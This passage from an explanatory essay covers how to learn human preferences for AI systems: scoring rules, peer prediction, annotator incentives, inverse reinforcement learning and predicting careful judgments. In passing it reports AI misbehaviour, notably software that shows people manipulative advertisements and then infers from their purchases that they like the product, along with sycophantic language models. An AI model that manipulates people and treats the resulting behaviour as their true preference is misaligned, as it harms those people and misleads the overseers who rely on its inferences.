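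Savage showed in 1971 how to build proper rules in general, and Gneiting and Raftery give a rigorous version. Take any convex function G, meaning one whose graph curves upward, and write G′ for its slope. Pay G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q) if the event happens and G(q) − qG′(q) if it doesn't. Someone who believes p and reports q then expects

G(q) + (p − q)G′(q) ≤ G(p)

The left side is the height at p of the tangent to the curve at q. A convex curve never lies below its tangents, so her expected score can't exceed G(p), which she achieves by reporting p. Choosing G(p) = p² − p gives the Brier score with its sign reversed.

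The main alternative is the logarithmic rule, whose penalty is −ln of the probability given to whatever happened. The forecaster who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.61 if she says 0.7, 0.76 if she says 0.9 and an infinite one if she says 1. The two rules differ most at extreme probabilities, and the lecture notes *Scoring Rules* point out that the logarithmic rule is more sensitive to small ones. If a disaster happens after one forecaster gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier penalties are almost the same, 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 6.9. This sensitivity is useful for judging forecasts of rare events, but it makes the rule awkward for paying ordinary respondents, who could lose an unlimited amount by carelessly giving zero probability to something that then happens.

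Under both rules, a person earns the most on average by reporting her true belief, but a slightly inaccurate report earns almost as much. In the lecture slides *Beliefs*, the payment is $1 minus the Brier penalty, so a person who believes 0.7 and says 0.8 loses one cent on average. At the $12 an hour that Li and colleagues paid their participants, a cent is three seconds' wages, so she has little reason to spend five minutes refining her estimate. The questioner can strengthen the incentive by scaling up the payments, but this costs more.

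### Beliefs mixed up with preferences

These proofs assume that a dollar is worth the same to the forecaster whatever happens. Suppose a café owner is offered either $1 if it rains or $1 if it stays dry, and has no preference. Under that assumption, she must think rain has a 50% chance. But her café has outdoor tables and makes no sales on wet days, so an extra dollar may be worth four times as much to her when it rains. She would then have no preference if she thought the chance of rain was 20%, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1.

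Her choice shows only that p × (value of a dollar in rain) equals (1 − p) × (value of a dollar in dry weather). More small bets at different odds would measure the ratio of those products more precisely, but they wouldn't separate her belief, p, from the value of a dollar in each kind of weather.

A proper scoring rule has the same weakness. If losses hurt her k times as much when it rains as when it's dry, and she believes the probability of rain is p, her best report under the Brier rule is kp / (kp + 1 − p). With k = 4, she would report 50% when she believes 20%.

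Dislike of risk also distorts reports. Suppose a forecaster gets $1 minus the Brier penalty, and her satisfaction rises with the square root of the payment. If she believes 0.7, her best report is about 0.65, because a report closer to one half makes the two possible payments more equal. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* argues that a questioner needs to know everything that drives a person's attitude to uncertainty to recover her belief with a proper rule. Experimenters can reduce the problem by paying in chances to win a fixed prize, since a person who cares only about winning has no reason to hedge. This doesn't help with the café owner if the prize is worth more to her on a wet day.

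Paying people to report a belief can also change the choice that the belief is about. Pęski and Stewart (2025), in *Nondistortionary belief elicitation*, study when a researcher can reward honest reports about a choice without disturbing it. For example, suppose a quiz contestant thinks that three possible answers have a 50%, 45% and 5% chance of being right. She wins a prize if her answer is correct, but she must also state her confidence in it and pay a Brier penalty of up to $1. If she reports her confidence honestly, her expected penalty is 25 cents for the likeliest answer and under 5 cents for the least likely. With any prize below 45 cents, she does better by choosing the answer she is nearly sure is wrong. A similar problem could arise when annotators choose the best of several responses and then rate their own confidence.

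### Weighting experts by their record

An honest expert may still be wrong about how much she knows. Structured expert elicitation checks this with calibration questions, whose answers the organisers know and the experts don't. In the best-known version, Roger Cooke's "classical model", each expert gives a low, a middle and a high value for every calibration question and every real one. She chooses the low and high values so that she thinks there is a 5% chance the truth is below the low value and a 5% chance it is above the high one.

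The organisers then compute two scores. Statistical accuracy measures how well an expert's stated ranges fit the known answers. Over 20 questions, about two answers should fall outside her ranges, and nine would be strong evidence of overconfidence. The information score is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if her accuracy is below a cutoff. Suppose three experts have accuracies of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.001 and information scores of 1, 1.5 and 2. The products are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.002, so they get about 62%, 37% and less than 1% of the weight. The third expert gives the narrowest ranges but gets almost no weight because too many answers fall outside them.

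Asking ten experts ten calibration questions adds more than eight hours of expert time if each answer takes five minutes, and somebody has to find suitable questions first. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) took 33 professional studies, weighted the experts by their performance on some of the calibration questions, and tested the combined forecasts on the rest. On an index that multiplies statistical accuracy by information, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. Most of that gain came from information, which roughly doubled, while statistical accuracy on the held-out questions was lower than with equal weights. The extra questions seem to make forecasts sharper but less reliable, so they are worth the effort only if the decision needs the sharper range.

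### When nobody will ever know the answer

Calibration questions and scoring rules both require a known correct answer, which is unavailable for questions such as whether a comment is offensive. For these questions, peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues introduced in 2005, scores a rater's answer against another rater's answer.

Suppose that comments come in two equally common kinds. One kind offends 80% of people and the other offends 20%. A rater who takes offence should infer an 80% chance that the comment is of the first kind, so the chance that another rater is also offended is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If she isn't offended, it is 0.32. The mechanism then works as follows:

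1. Each rater privately reports "offensive" or "fine".
2. The organiser turns the first rater's report into a prediction about the second: a 68% chance of "offensive" if she reported "offensive", and 32% if she reported "fine".
3. The organiser applies the Brier rule to that prediction, using the second rater's report as the outcome.

If the first rater is offended and reports it, she expects a penalty of 0.22. If she reports "fine" instead, she expects a penalty of 0.35. So honesty is best for her if the second rater is honest. Honesty is an equilibrium when it is each person's best policy given that the others are honest.

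Honest reporting isn't the only equilibrium. If both raters always report "fine" without reading anything, each gets a penalty of 0.10, less than half the penalty for honest raters. The organiser also has to know the 68% and 32% figures in advance.

In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh removed both difficulties for yes-or-no questions by having each person answer many of them. In this kind of scheme, a rater gains a point when she agrees with a peer on the same comment and loses one when her answer to that comment matches the peer's answer to a different comment. Honest raters in the example agree 68% of the time on the same comment and 50% on different ones, so they score 0.18 on average. Raters who always say "fine" agree every time in both cases, so they score zero.

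Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, needs only one question, but each respondent has to answer it twice over. She gives her own opinion and predicts what share of people will give each answer. If she chooses answer k, her score is

ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α Σ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

Here x̄ₖ is the share of people who chose k, ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and yⱼ is her own prediction for answer j. The sum runs over all the answers and is zero if her predictions are exact and negative otherwise. The positive weight α sets how much the sum counts. The first term rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. If everyone predicts that 30% of people hold an opinion and 40% do, that opinion scores 0.29 on this term, while the majority opinion, predicted at 70% but held by 60%, scores −0.15. The rule therefore doesn't simply favour the popular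 answer.

Truthful answers have a higher expected score because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. In the example, offended raters predict that 68% will say "offensive" and the rest predict 32%. If the comment is the kind that offends 80% of raters, the geometric mean of those predictions is about 58.5%, so "offensive" scores ln(0.80/0.585) = 0.31, while "fine" scores −0.62. For the other kind of comment, the two scores are reversed. An offended rater thinks there is an 80% chance that the comment is the first kind, so she expects to score 0.13 by saying "offensive" and −0.43 by saying "fine". The organiser doesn't need to know any of these probabilities beforehand, whereas the original peer prediction scheme requires them.

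Prelec's proof makes the strong assumptions that the crowd is very large and that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed, revises them correctly in light of their own opinion, and expects others to be honest. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) calls the need for shared starting beliefs the biggest practical barrier to peer prediction. The assumption of shared beliefs fails for people who know their tastes are unusual. Suppose a rater finds a comment offensive but believes that only 10% of people will say so, and that others will predict 50%. She expects the first term of her score to be −1.61 if she answers honestly and 0.59 if she says "fine", so the serum rewards her for hiding a minority view. The same paper offers a proof that a large and diverse pool can make up for differing starting beliefs, but its experiments used language models rather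 than people.

Honesty is again only one of several equilibria. If all respondents swapped the words "offensive" and "fine" and adjusted their predictions to match, they would score the same as if they had all answered honestly.

The theorems concern average scores, but companies often pay a fixed bonus to anyone who scores above a threshold, and the strategy with the best average score may not be the most likely to earn the bonus. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stronger guarantee, that honesty is at least as likely as any other strategy to reach the threshold, wherever it is set. The paper finds that no existing mechanism meets this standard without strong assumptions, and proposes one that does for questions with two possible answers.

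### Paying people who label data for AI

Annotators can now coordinate unintentionally by using the same language model. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that as many as 40% of workers on one platform used language models to cheat on a summarising task. In the example above, two raters who paste every comment into the same model would always give the same comment the same label. If the model calls half of all comments offensive, their labels for two different comments would match half the time. Their average score would be 0.50, compared with 0.18 for honest raters.

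Zhang and colleagues propose that the buyer also use a model to label the comments. The scheme then compares answers only among comments that the buyer's model gave the same label. Two copiers now agree every time, whether their answers are about the same comment or different ones, so their score falls to zero. Honest raters still score above zero if they notice things in a comment that the model's label doesn't capture.

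The new score was tested on two real datasets, one of social media comments and one of 10,461 comparisons between AI responses, with some of the labellers replaced by simulated cheats. Some cheats copied GPT-4, some answered at random and some usually gave the most common label. Performance was measured as the chance that a randomly chosen real labeller scores higher than a randomly chosen cheat, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the AI comparisons, the new score averaged 0.85 and the standard agreement score averaged 0.70. In the worst tenth of the simulated crowds, the figures were 0.77 and 0.43, so the standard score could rank cheats above real labellers. On the social media comments, the average gain was only 0.01 or 0.02.

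The protection is weaker if cheats use a different model from the buyer's. It also doesn't protect against raters who do the work and then mix their answers with the model's, because separate outputs from the same model remained correlated even after the adjustment. GPT-4 was the strongest model tested, and a model that matches human preferences more closely would make honest raters harder to distinguish from cheats.

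A simpler check is to hide questions with known answers among the ordinary ones. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is difficult with preference labels because two careful annotators can legitimately disagree. It proposes checking whether each annotator's own answers are consistent instead. This avoids penalizing unusual tastes, but a person who follows a mechanical rule, such as always choosing the shorter response, would also pass.

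They also compare ways of basing pay on such checks. With a single bonus for passing, annotators can reduce their effort until they are just above the pass mark. The gap between the company's result and the ideal one then shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of answers checked. If pay rises steadily with measured quality, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Going from 25 checks to 100 would therefore cut the gap to about 42% of its original size with the bonus and to 25% with steadily rising pay. These percentages are only a rough guide because they come from theoretical rates for large n.

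Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, tested hidden questions on 90 paid annotators. The questions were comparisons on which a reward model was very confident, so that the answers would be clear. They were tested against the instructions that surveys often use as checks, such as "Please select the first option". Annotators who got every hidden comparison right were more accurate on the other questions than those who missed one, and this gap was larger than the one for the instructions. The hidden comparisons were evidently better at identifying careful workers. But the experiment didn't compare payment with no payment, so it doesn't show that the bonus made anyone more careful. Annotators with unusual tastes might also fail questions on which a reward model is confident.

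Few studies have yet directly tested whether these payments make human labellers more truthful. Some recent work applies the scores to models instead. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), for example, uses Prelec's serum to train language models not to flatter users.

Small payments are also unlikely to sway labellers who care how the finished system behaves. Suppose three people rate how formal an assistant should be, from 0 to 10, and the developer uses the average. If they want 3, 4 and 6, honest answers give 4.3, but the third person can raise the result to 5.7 by saying 10. Using the median removes her incentive to exaggerate, since the result is 4 whether she says 6 or 10. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes payments as often impractical and proposes a training method that resists such manipulation without them. However,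 *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes a trade-off between giving labellers a reason to be honest and the quality of the final system. The median illustrates this trade-off because it ignores how far the third person's preference is from the result, even when she is honest.

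## Can watching what people do replace asking them?

People rarely choose which train to take or what to eat for lunch in order to mislead a researcher, so observing behaviour avoids much of the trouble with paying people to answer honestly. It also takes none of their time, and shops, map services and hospitals already hold records of millions of choices. Inferring preferences from those choices is hard, because a record of what someone did doesn't show why she did it or whether she thought it was a mistake.

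### From choices to rewards

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores outcomes, and the software searches for behaviour that earns a high score. In inverse reinforcement learning, the software observes behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain that a reward function is more useful than a direct copy of a person's behaviour when a system has to outperform the person or act in a new environment. For example, a program that has learned that a driver will accept ten extra minutes to avoid motorways can plan her route in a city she has never visited, where a copy of her past turns would be no help.

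Most methods allow for some carelessness by assuming that the probability of an action a rises with its value:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × value of a)

An action's value includes whatever the action leads to later. β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and as β grows, she comes closer to always choosing the best action. With two actions, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with the difference between their values multiplied by β.

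Suppose a commuter takes the train on 88 days out of 100 and the bus on the other 12, and the fares are the same. The formula gives 88% when β times the difference in value is 2, but many pairs of numbers multiply to 2. With value measured in dollars, two of them are:

| Assumed β | How much more she values the train | Chance she takes the train if it costs $3 more |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $0.50 | about 1 in 22,000 |
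| 0.2 | $10.00 | 80% |

In the first row she chooses carefully but has only a slight preference, while in the second she chooses carelessly but has a strong one. A program that buys her tickets should pay $3 extra for the train only in the second case. Watching her for another thousand days at equal fares wouldn't show which row describes her, but seeing how she responds to a fare rise would, provided that she chooses as carefully as before.

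### Mistakes with a pattern

Methods that make no allowance for error can fail completely. Suppose a diner picks soup over salad, salad over pasta, and pasta over soup. The only utility function that makes all three choices optimal rates the dishes equally, so it can't help choose a dish for her. Nielsen and Jensen (2004), in *Learning a decision makers utility function from (possibly) inconsistent behavior*, avoid this problem by treating inconsistent choices as random errors. One of their algorithms learns from a batch of observations, and the other keeps adapting in case preferences change. They report that both approach the person's true utility function even with very few observations.

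More data doesn't help with Jack, the smoker who wants to quit. If he smokes in response to 95 of every 100 urges, the noisy-choice formula implies that he values smoking more than abstaining. Ten thousand more observations would only strengthen that inference.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) builds specific errors into its model of how people choose. The simulated people can hold false beliefs. They can also discount the future hyperbolically, dividing the value of an outcome d steps away by 1 + kd, where a larger k means more impatience. Someone who discounts this way may prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

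In one of their scenarios, Alice sets off towards a vegetarian café but stops to eat at a donut store on the way. To add some numbers, suppose k is 1, the donuts are worth 6 to her and the café is worth 10. At the start, the donut store is three steps away and the café five, so their discounted values are 6/4 = 1.5 and 10/6 = 1.67, and she heads for the café. At the door of the donut store, the donuts are worth the full 6, while the café, now two steps away, has a discounted value of 10/3 = 3.3, so she goes in for donuts.

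An observer who knew k and the value of the donuts could infer from this one walk that the café is worth more than 9, or she wouldn't have set out for it, and less than 18, or she would have walked past the donuts. A model that allows only for random error can't explain her route well.

Another character, Beth, has similar preferences but foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to the café. Her detour could also mean she was heading for a noodle shop and didn't know it was closed. The program assigns a probability to each explanation, so it doesn't have to pick one when the evidence is thin.

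Evans and colleagues compared the program's inferences with those of human onlookers. In one test, a character ate at the donut store on two trips and at the café on one. The program gave a 59% probability that he preferred the café, and 54% of 50 participants also thought he did. A model without time inconsistency inferred that he preferred donuts. The participants evidently did more than count visits, but they may have been evenly split, since the margin of error on the 54% was 7 percentage points. The character was also invented, so there was no true preference to check against, and Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than onlookers' opinions.

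Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, look for the source of the errors in the brain. They cite evidence that the brain has at least two systems for valuing options: a "model-free", or habitual, system that repeats whatever worked before, and a slower "model-based" system that evaluates actions by their likely results. They suggest that the model-based system may contain something like a consistent utility function, which is hard to see in behaviour because the habitual system often overrides it. Neuroscientists might then predict when habit takes over and discount those choices. This explanation fits Jack better than random error does, but it was a proposal for research rather than a working method. It also assumes that people would prefer their deliberate valuations to their habits, when someone might reasonably want to keep a habit she has never thought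 about.

### Why behaviour alone can't settle the matter

Evans and colleagues' program could recognise temptation because its designers had included it among the possible errors. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what a system could infer without such help. They divide an explanation of a person's behaviour into a reward function, which describes what she wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes all her skill and biases.

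For a simple illustration, suppose a woman takes cake whenever someone offers it. At least three explanations fit:

| What she wants | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| She likes cake | Always picks the best option | Takes the cake |
| She dislikes cake | Always picks the worst option | Takes the cake |
| She doesn't care | Follows a fixed routine | Takes the cake |

More observation doesn't help to show which explanation of a person's behaviour is right, because the competing explanations all predict the same actions. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even if an observer already knew how the person would act in every possible situation, every reward function would still be compatible with that behaviour for some planner, meaning some way of turning rewards into actions.

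A capable assistant would bring her cake if the first explanation is right and keep it away if the second is. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the assistant does, its loss is at least half the largest possible under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation that fits, a rule known as Occam's razor. We can't use it here to decide whether the woman likes cake or hates it and perfectly defeats her own aims. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The cake hater sounds more complicated, but a programmer can turn the cake lover into the cake hater by adding only two minus signs, one to reverse what she wants and another to reverse how she chooses.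 The two programs are therefore almost equally long.

The explanation in which she wants nothing may even be simpler than a realistic one. Any explanation has to reproduce all her behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than a bare description of that behaviour. The fixed-routine explanation is that description plus a reward of zero for everything, so it is close to the minimum length. A realistic explanation also has to specify which choices are errors and how large the errors are. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of someone's biases would have to include details like that.

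They prove the results about the minus signs and the fixed routine for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture, but don't prove, that realistic explanations are longer. Part of their evidence is that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently. Even if the conjecture is false, the minus signs are enough to prevent Occam's razor from picking out the right explanation.

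Nobody, including Armstrong and Mindermann, seriously believes that people who eat cake hate it. They conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, which they couldn't have learned from observation alone. A system needs some of these assumptions too. It could assume, for instance, that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, which rules out the idea that cake eaters hate cake. But this doesn't settle whether Jack loves smoking or can't stop, because he could be fairly good at getting what he wants in general either way. Mistakes about people like Jack seem a much more realistic danger than mistakes about cake eaters.

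### Adding assumptions or evidence

The same kind of data can be much more or less informative depending on what a system assumes about a person's errors. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies people who are still finding out what they like, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. If the system assumes only that her average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, it can learn which genre is best for her by predicting that her latest choice is the best one. Its total loss will exceed hers by at most about one bad choice. But it can't learn how much she likes the other genres, because she could watch thrillers every night whether she finds documentaries nearly as good or can't stand them.

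If her choices instead follow the exp(β × value) rule as she learns, she will keep watching the occasional documentary, and its frequency shows how much she values it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that counting her choices then gives increasingly accurate values for every genre. The observer has to know β, which measures how careful she is, to calculate these values. Their results are mathematical, and they don't test whether real viewers follow either pattern.

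What people say can help show which of their habits they regret. The post *Learning (meta-)preferences* proposes starting from revealed preferences and correcting them for bias, counting something as a bias only if the person would agree that it is one. Such views are meta-preferences, or preferences about one's own preferences and ways of deciding. People express some of them in conversation, as Jack does when he says he wants to quit. Meta-preferences can have exceptions. A dinner guest may want her choices not to depend on options she turns down, yet take the second-largest slice of cake to avoid seeming greedy. She would probably stand by that choice, so a system that "corrected" it would be wrong.

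The impossibility argument also applies to speech, because talking is behaviour. Someone who hates cake but always acts against her own preferences would say that she loves it. To use her words as evidence, a system has to assume that people mostly mean what they say and know what they want. That is usually reasonable, but Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment in which it failed. Researchers asked men which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Very few noticed, and the rest readily explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected.

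A system that asks the questions itself can also influence the answers by how it asks. *Learning (meta-)preferences* suggests relying on data the system could not have affected, such as the person's behaviour over the past year. Once a system is in use, it can influence the behaviour it learns from as well. Armstrong and Mindermann describe software that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the product.

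Evidence from inside a decision maker might distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand, but Bob is betting very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have judged from his manner that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read the code to see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's confidence, and whether she called because she expected to win or to lose. But they would have to know that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really stood for that, and with brain data they would have to work out what each signal stood for without any labels.

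### Decisions that reveal a trade-off

In some settings, modest assumptions are enough to recover a preference exactly. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, study inverse decision theory, in which an observer watches someone make a series of yes-or-no decisions without knowing for certain which answer is right. In their main example, an emergency doctor decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let c be the cost of treating someone who isn't having one and 1 − c the cost of failing to treat someone who is. If the chance of a heart attack is q, then

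expected cost of treating = (1 − q) × c

expected cost of not treating = q × (1 − c)

Treating is at least as good as not treating when q ≥ c, so a doctor who minimises expected loss treats every patient whose risk q is at least c. Suppose she treats everyone with a risk of 12% or more and nobody with a risk of 8% or less. Then c is between 0.08 and 0.12, so she regards a missed heart attack as between 7 and 12 times as bad as needless treatment.

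These inferences depend on difficult cases. If tests always showed for certain who was having a heart attack, every sensible doctor would make the same decisions, whatever her value of c. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method could then estimate c reliably, however many decisions it used.

They also calculate how many decisions are enough. To get within ε of c with probability at least 1 − δ, the observer needs

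m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p × ε)

Here p measures how common cases near the threshold are. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, if 2% of patients have a risk within two percentage points above the threshold and another 2% within two points below it, then p = 1 and 185 decisions are enough. If such patients are ten times rarer, the number rises to 1,845. Laidlaw and Russell also prove a lower limit that grows in the same way. When p = 1, that limit is 15 decisions, so a better method might need far fewer than 185, but no method could work for every doctor with only a handful.

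This can work even if the doctor doesn't use all the evidence. Suppose c is 0.1, but in a hectic ward she looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. One patient's full record implies a 40% risk, but those two measurements alone imply 5%, so she doesn't treat him. An observer who assumes she read the whole record will conclude that c is above 0.4, which would mean she cares little about missing heart attacks. If the observer knows which measurements she used, he can calculate the risk from those alone, and the same sample-size formula applies.

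If he has to work out which measurements she used, he needs more data, and a further technical condition on how her decisions would change with c must hold. Halving the margin of error then takes about four times as many decisions, compared with twice as many when he doesn't have to work out the measurements. If he knows only that her decisions are close to the best possible, even unlimited data may not pin down c.

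This result is compatible with the impossibility argument because Laidlaw and Russell assume much of what, according to that argument, behaviour can't reveal. They assume that a correct decision is always better than an incorrect one, which excludes a doctor who wants her patients to die. They also assume that the doctor minimises expected cost using accurate probabilities, at least for the evidence she considers. If she believes that every patient's risk is twice what it really is, she will start treating at a true risk of 5%, and the observer will conclude that she considers a missed heart attack 19 times as bad as needless treatment, when the right figure is 9. Her decisions reflect both her belief and her preference, as the café owner's bets on rain did.

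### What observation costs

Recording those 185 decisions would take none of the doctor's time, but the observer also needs to know each patient's risk. Somebody has to estimate it from other patients' records, including those of people doctors sent home untreated. Laidlaw and Russell treat these risks as known but acknowledge that in practice they rarely are. The observer also has to find out which measurements the doctor used, and the quickest way is probably to ask her.

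Asking the doctor for her threshold would take a minute. But her answer might be less accurate than a threshold inferred from her behaviour, because people may judge abstract comparisons differently from real cases, as Laidlaw and Russell note. Observation is therefore most attractive when somebody has already estimated the risks for another purpose, or when one estimate can serve for hundreds of doctors.

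Researchers are also applying inverse reinforcement learning to language models, as in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) and *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026). *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) explains that the method learns from experts' demonstrations, whereas a reward model usually learns from comparisons. For a chat assistant, a demonstration could be an answer written by an expert. Writing an answer takes longer than choosing between two answers, but using existing text requires no new human work. The software still needs an assumption about the writers' errors, because a writer may have kept an answer short out of preference or because of a deadline.

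The commuter is a much easier case than the doctor. Fares change without researchers intervening, she makes the choice every day, and she probably knows what both journeys are like. After a few fare changes, her travel records could show how much the train is worth to her more precisely than she could say herself. But years of records of Jack's smoking would be less useful than hearing him say once that he wants to quit. A system could then use the records to learn when he is most likely to give in.

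## Can quick answers stand in for careful ones?

A smoker who has already thought at length about quitting can say in two seconds that he wants to. People who check facts or rate AI responses are usually seeing each question for the first time, and a careful answer may take them far longer than a quick one. A student can tell within 30 seconds whether a recorded lecture is audible and on topic, but it could take five hours of checking sources to find that it is full of errors. To save some of that work, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, proposed collecting many quick judgments and a few careful ones, then training a model to predict the careful ones.

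As a hypothetical example, suppose a company wants to know how harmful people would consider 1,000 posts, on a scale from 0 to 100, if they thought carefully. A quick rating takes 15 seconds and a careful one takes 255. Quick ratings of all the posts average 60. On 50 posts picked at random, the raters keep thinking for the full 255 seconds and lower their ratings by 15 points on average, so the company estimates that careful ratings of all the posts would average 45.

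Quick answers save work when thinking longer changes them by a predictable amount, because the precision of the estimate depends on how much the changes vary. If the changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is 20/√50 = 2.8. The whole exercise takes 7.5 hours, enough time to rate 106 posts carefully and none quickly. If careful ratings have a standard deviation of 30 from post to post, using only careful ratings gives a standard error of 30/√106 = 2.9, so the quick ratings have hardly helped. But if the changes have a standard deviation of only 10, the error with quick ratings falls to 1.4, and matching it with careful ratings alone would take more than four times as long.

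### The 2018 experiment

Evans and colleagues tried the idea on two kinds of question. Fermi questions, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, require a rough estimate, and participants had to answer them without looking anything up. For political questions, participants judged whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true, and they could search the web. They gave each answer as a probability and tried to minimise its squared distance from the truth, which for political statements meant the verdict of professional fact-checkers.

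Each participant answered the same question up to three times. On a Fermi question they had 15 seconds for a first answer, another 60 to revise it and another 180 to revise it again. For political statements, these periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. More than 800 people gave about 25,000 judgments. In the main experiment they were volunteers who wanted to get better at judging probabilities. The researchers had run a pilot with paid online workers, but struggled to design a payment scheme that rewarded effort without encouraging people to look up the answers.

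The models had to predict a participant's final answer, whether or not it was correct. In the easiest version, they trained on all the careful answers outside the test set. In the hardest, the researchers hid about 97% of those careful answers, which left mostly quick ones. A hierarchical regression, one of the two best methods, pooled everybody's answers to a question and estimated how they changed with time. The table compares its mean squared error with those of two simple predictions.

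| Prediction of the careful answer | Fermi | Political |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Regression with about 3% of careful answers | 0.114 | 0.127 |
| Regression with about 10% of careful answers | 0.107 | 0.126 |
| Regression with all careful answers | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Typical human answer, given the truth | 0.111 | 0.112 |

On Fermi questions, the regression beat the constant guess by 0.040 with all the careful answers and by 0.024 with 3% of them, so it kept 60% of the improvement. On political statements, it kept 0.010 out of 0.014, or about 70%. If participants had always used their full time, collecting the reduced set of answers would have taken about a tenth as long as collecting the full set.

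However, there was little improvement to preserve. On Fermi questions, the typical error, found by taking square roots, was 37 percentage points for the constant guess, 34 for the regression with few careful answers and 31 with all of them. On political statements, even full training reduced it only from 37 to 35.

The results also don't show how much the quick answers contributed, because Evans and colleagues report no version trained only on the few careful answers. For 80% of the test cases, they removed the participant's own quick answer from the training data, so the regression was mostly predicting one person's careful answer from other people's answers. The person's own quick answer might predict their careful answer much better.

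Evans and colleagues themselves judged the dataset poorly suited to the test. Careful answers were more accurate than quick ones, but by less than the researchers had hoped, so the data contained little information about the effect of thinking longer. Half the participants answered five questions or fewer, and the researchers couldn't rule out that the best two-thirds of participants were all equally skilled. There were fewer than 2,500 questions of each kind, too few for the models to learn much from the wording. The regression did well but ignored both the text of the question and the identity of the person, so it had no basis for judging a question that nobody had answered.

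They recommended tasks where a little more work gives a slightly better answer, and questions of taste as well as fact. They had tried one such task, asking researchers how useful particular machine-learning papers were for their own work, but too few volunteers took part.

### What newer models add

Models in 2018 could make little use of the questions' text, and the language models the team tried tended to overfit the small dataset. Current models can use the text and answer many of the questions correctly. The data and code are still public in the *Predicting Slow Judgments* repository, so a new test would be cheap.

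Having the true answers would not be enough to predict people's careful ones. A predictor that always gave the true answer with complete confidence had an error of 0.216 on Fermi questions and 0.242 on political ones, much worse than always answering 50%, because participants were often unsure or wrong. The predictor in the last row of the table also had the true answers, but it adjusted for how people typically respond to true and false statements. On Fermi questions, it did only slightly better than the regression with 3% of the careful answers. Ought's project description, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, adds that a system should recognise unfamiliar cases and act cautiously, for example by asking a human for guidance.

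Opinions are a harder test than facts, and deliberative polls provide data for it. Organisers of such a poll survey a representative group, give its members time and resources to consider an issue, and survey them again to see what changed (*DeliberationBench*, 2026). In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) built AI agents from the first-survey records of 498 respondents to a 2017 South Korean poll about two nuclear reactors. The agents reproduced neither the panel's initial opinions nor how those opinions changed.

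Jang and colleagues also ran simulated debates on other policy questions, in which the agents evidently changed their positions for reasons that had little to do with the other side's arguments. The debates looked convincing, with between 35% and 50% of the agents changing sides over three rounds. But for five of the six models, the groups' final positions were nearly the same when each agent could see only its own earlier remarks. Asking the main model's agents the same question again, with no debate, changed 16% of their answers. The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning, so a model that reasons at length might do better.

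Developers of reward models now face a version of the 2018 problem with far more data. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) starts with 155,577 human comparisons of AI responses, plus cheap labels from an AI judge that match the human ones 68% of the time. It aims to weight this data so that a reward model does well on a small target set, using 3,000 target comparisons to guide the weighting and 547 to test it. The target comparisons involve specialist requests, but annotators may not have spent longer on them. The method may therefore help a model predict judgments on difficult subjects without helping it predict careful judgments.

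### Labels with no preference behind them

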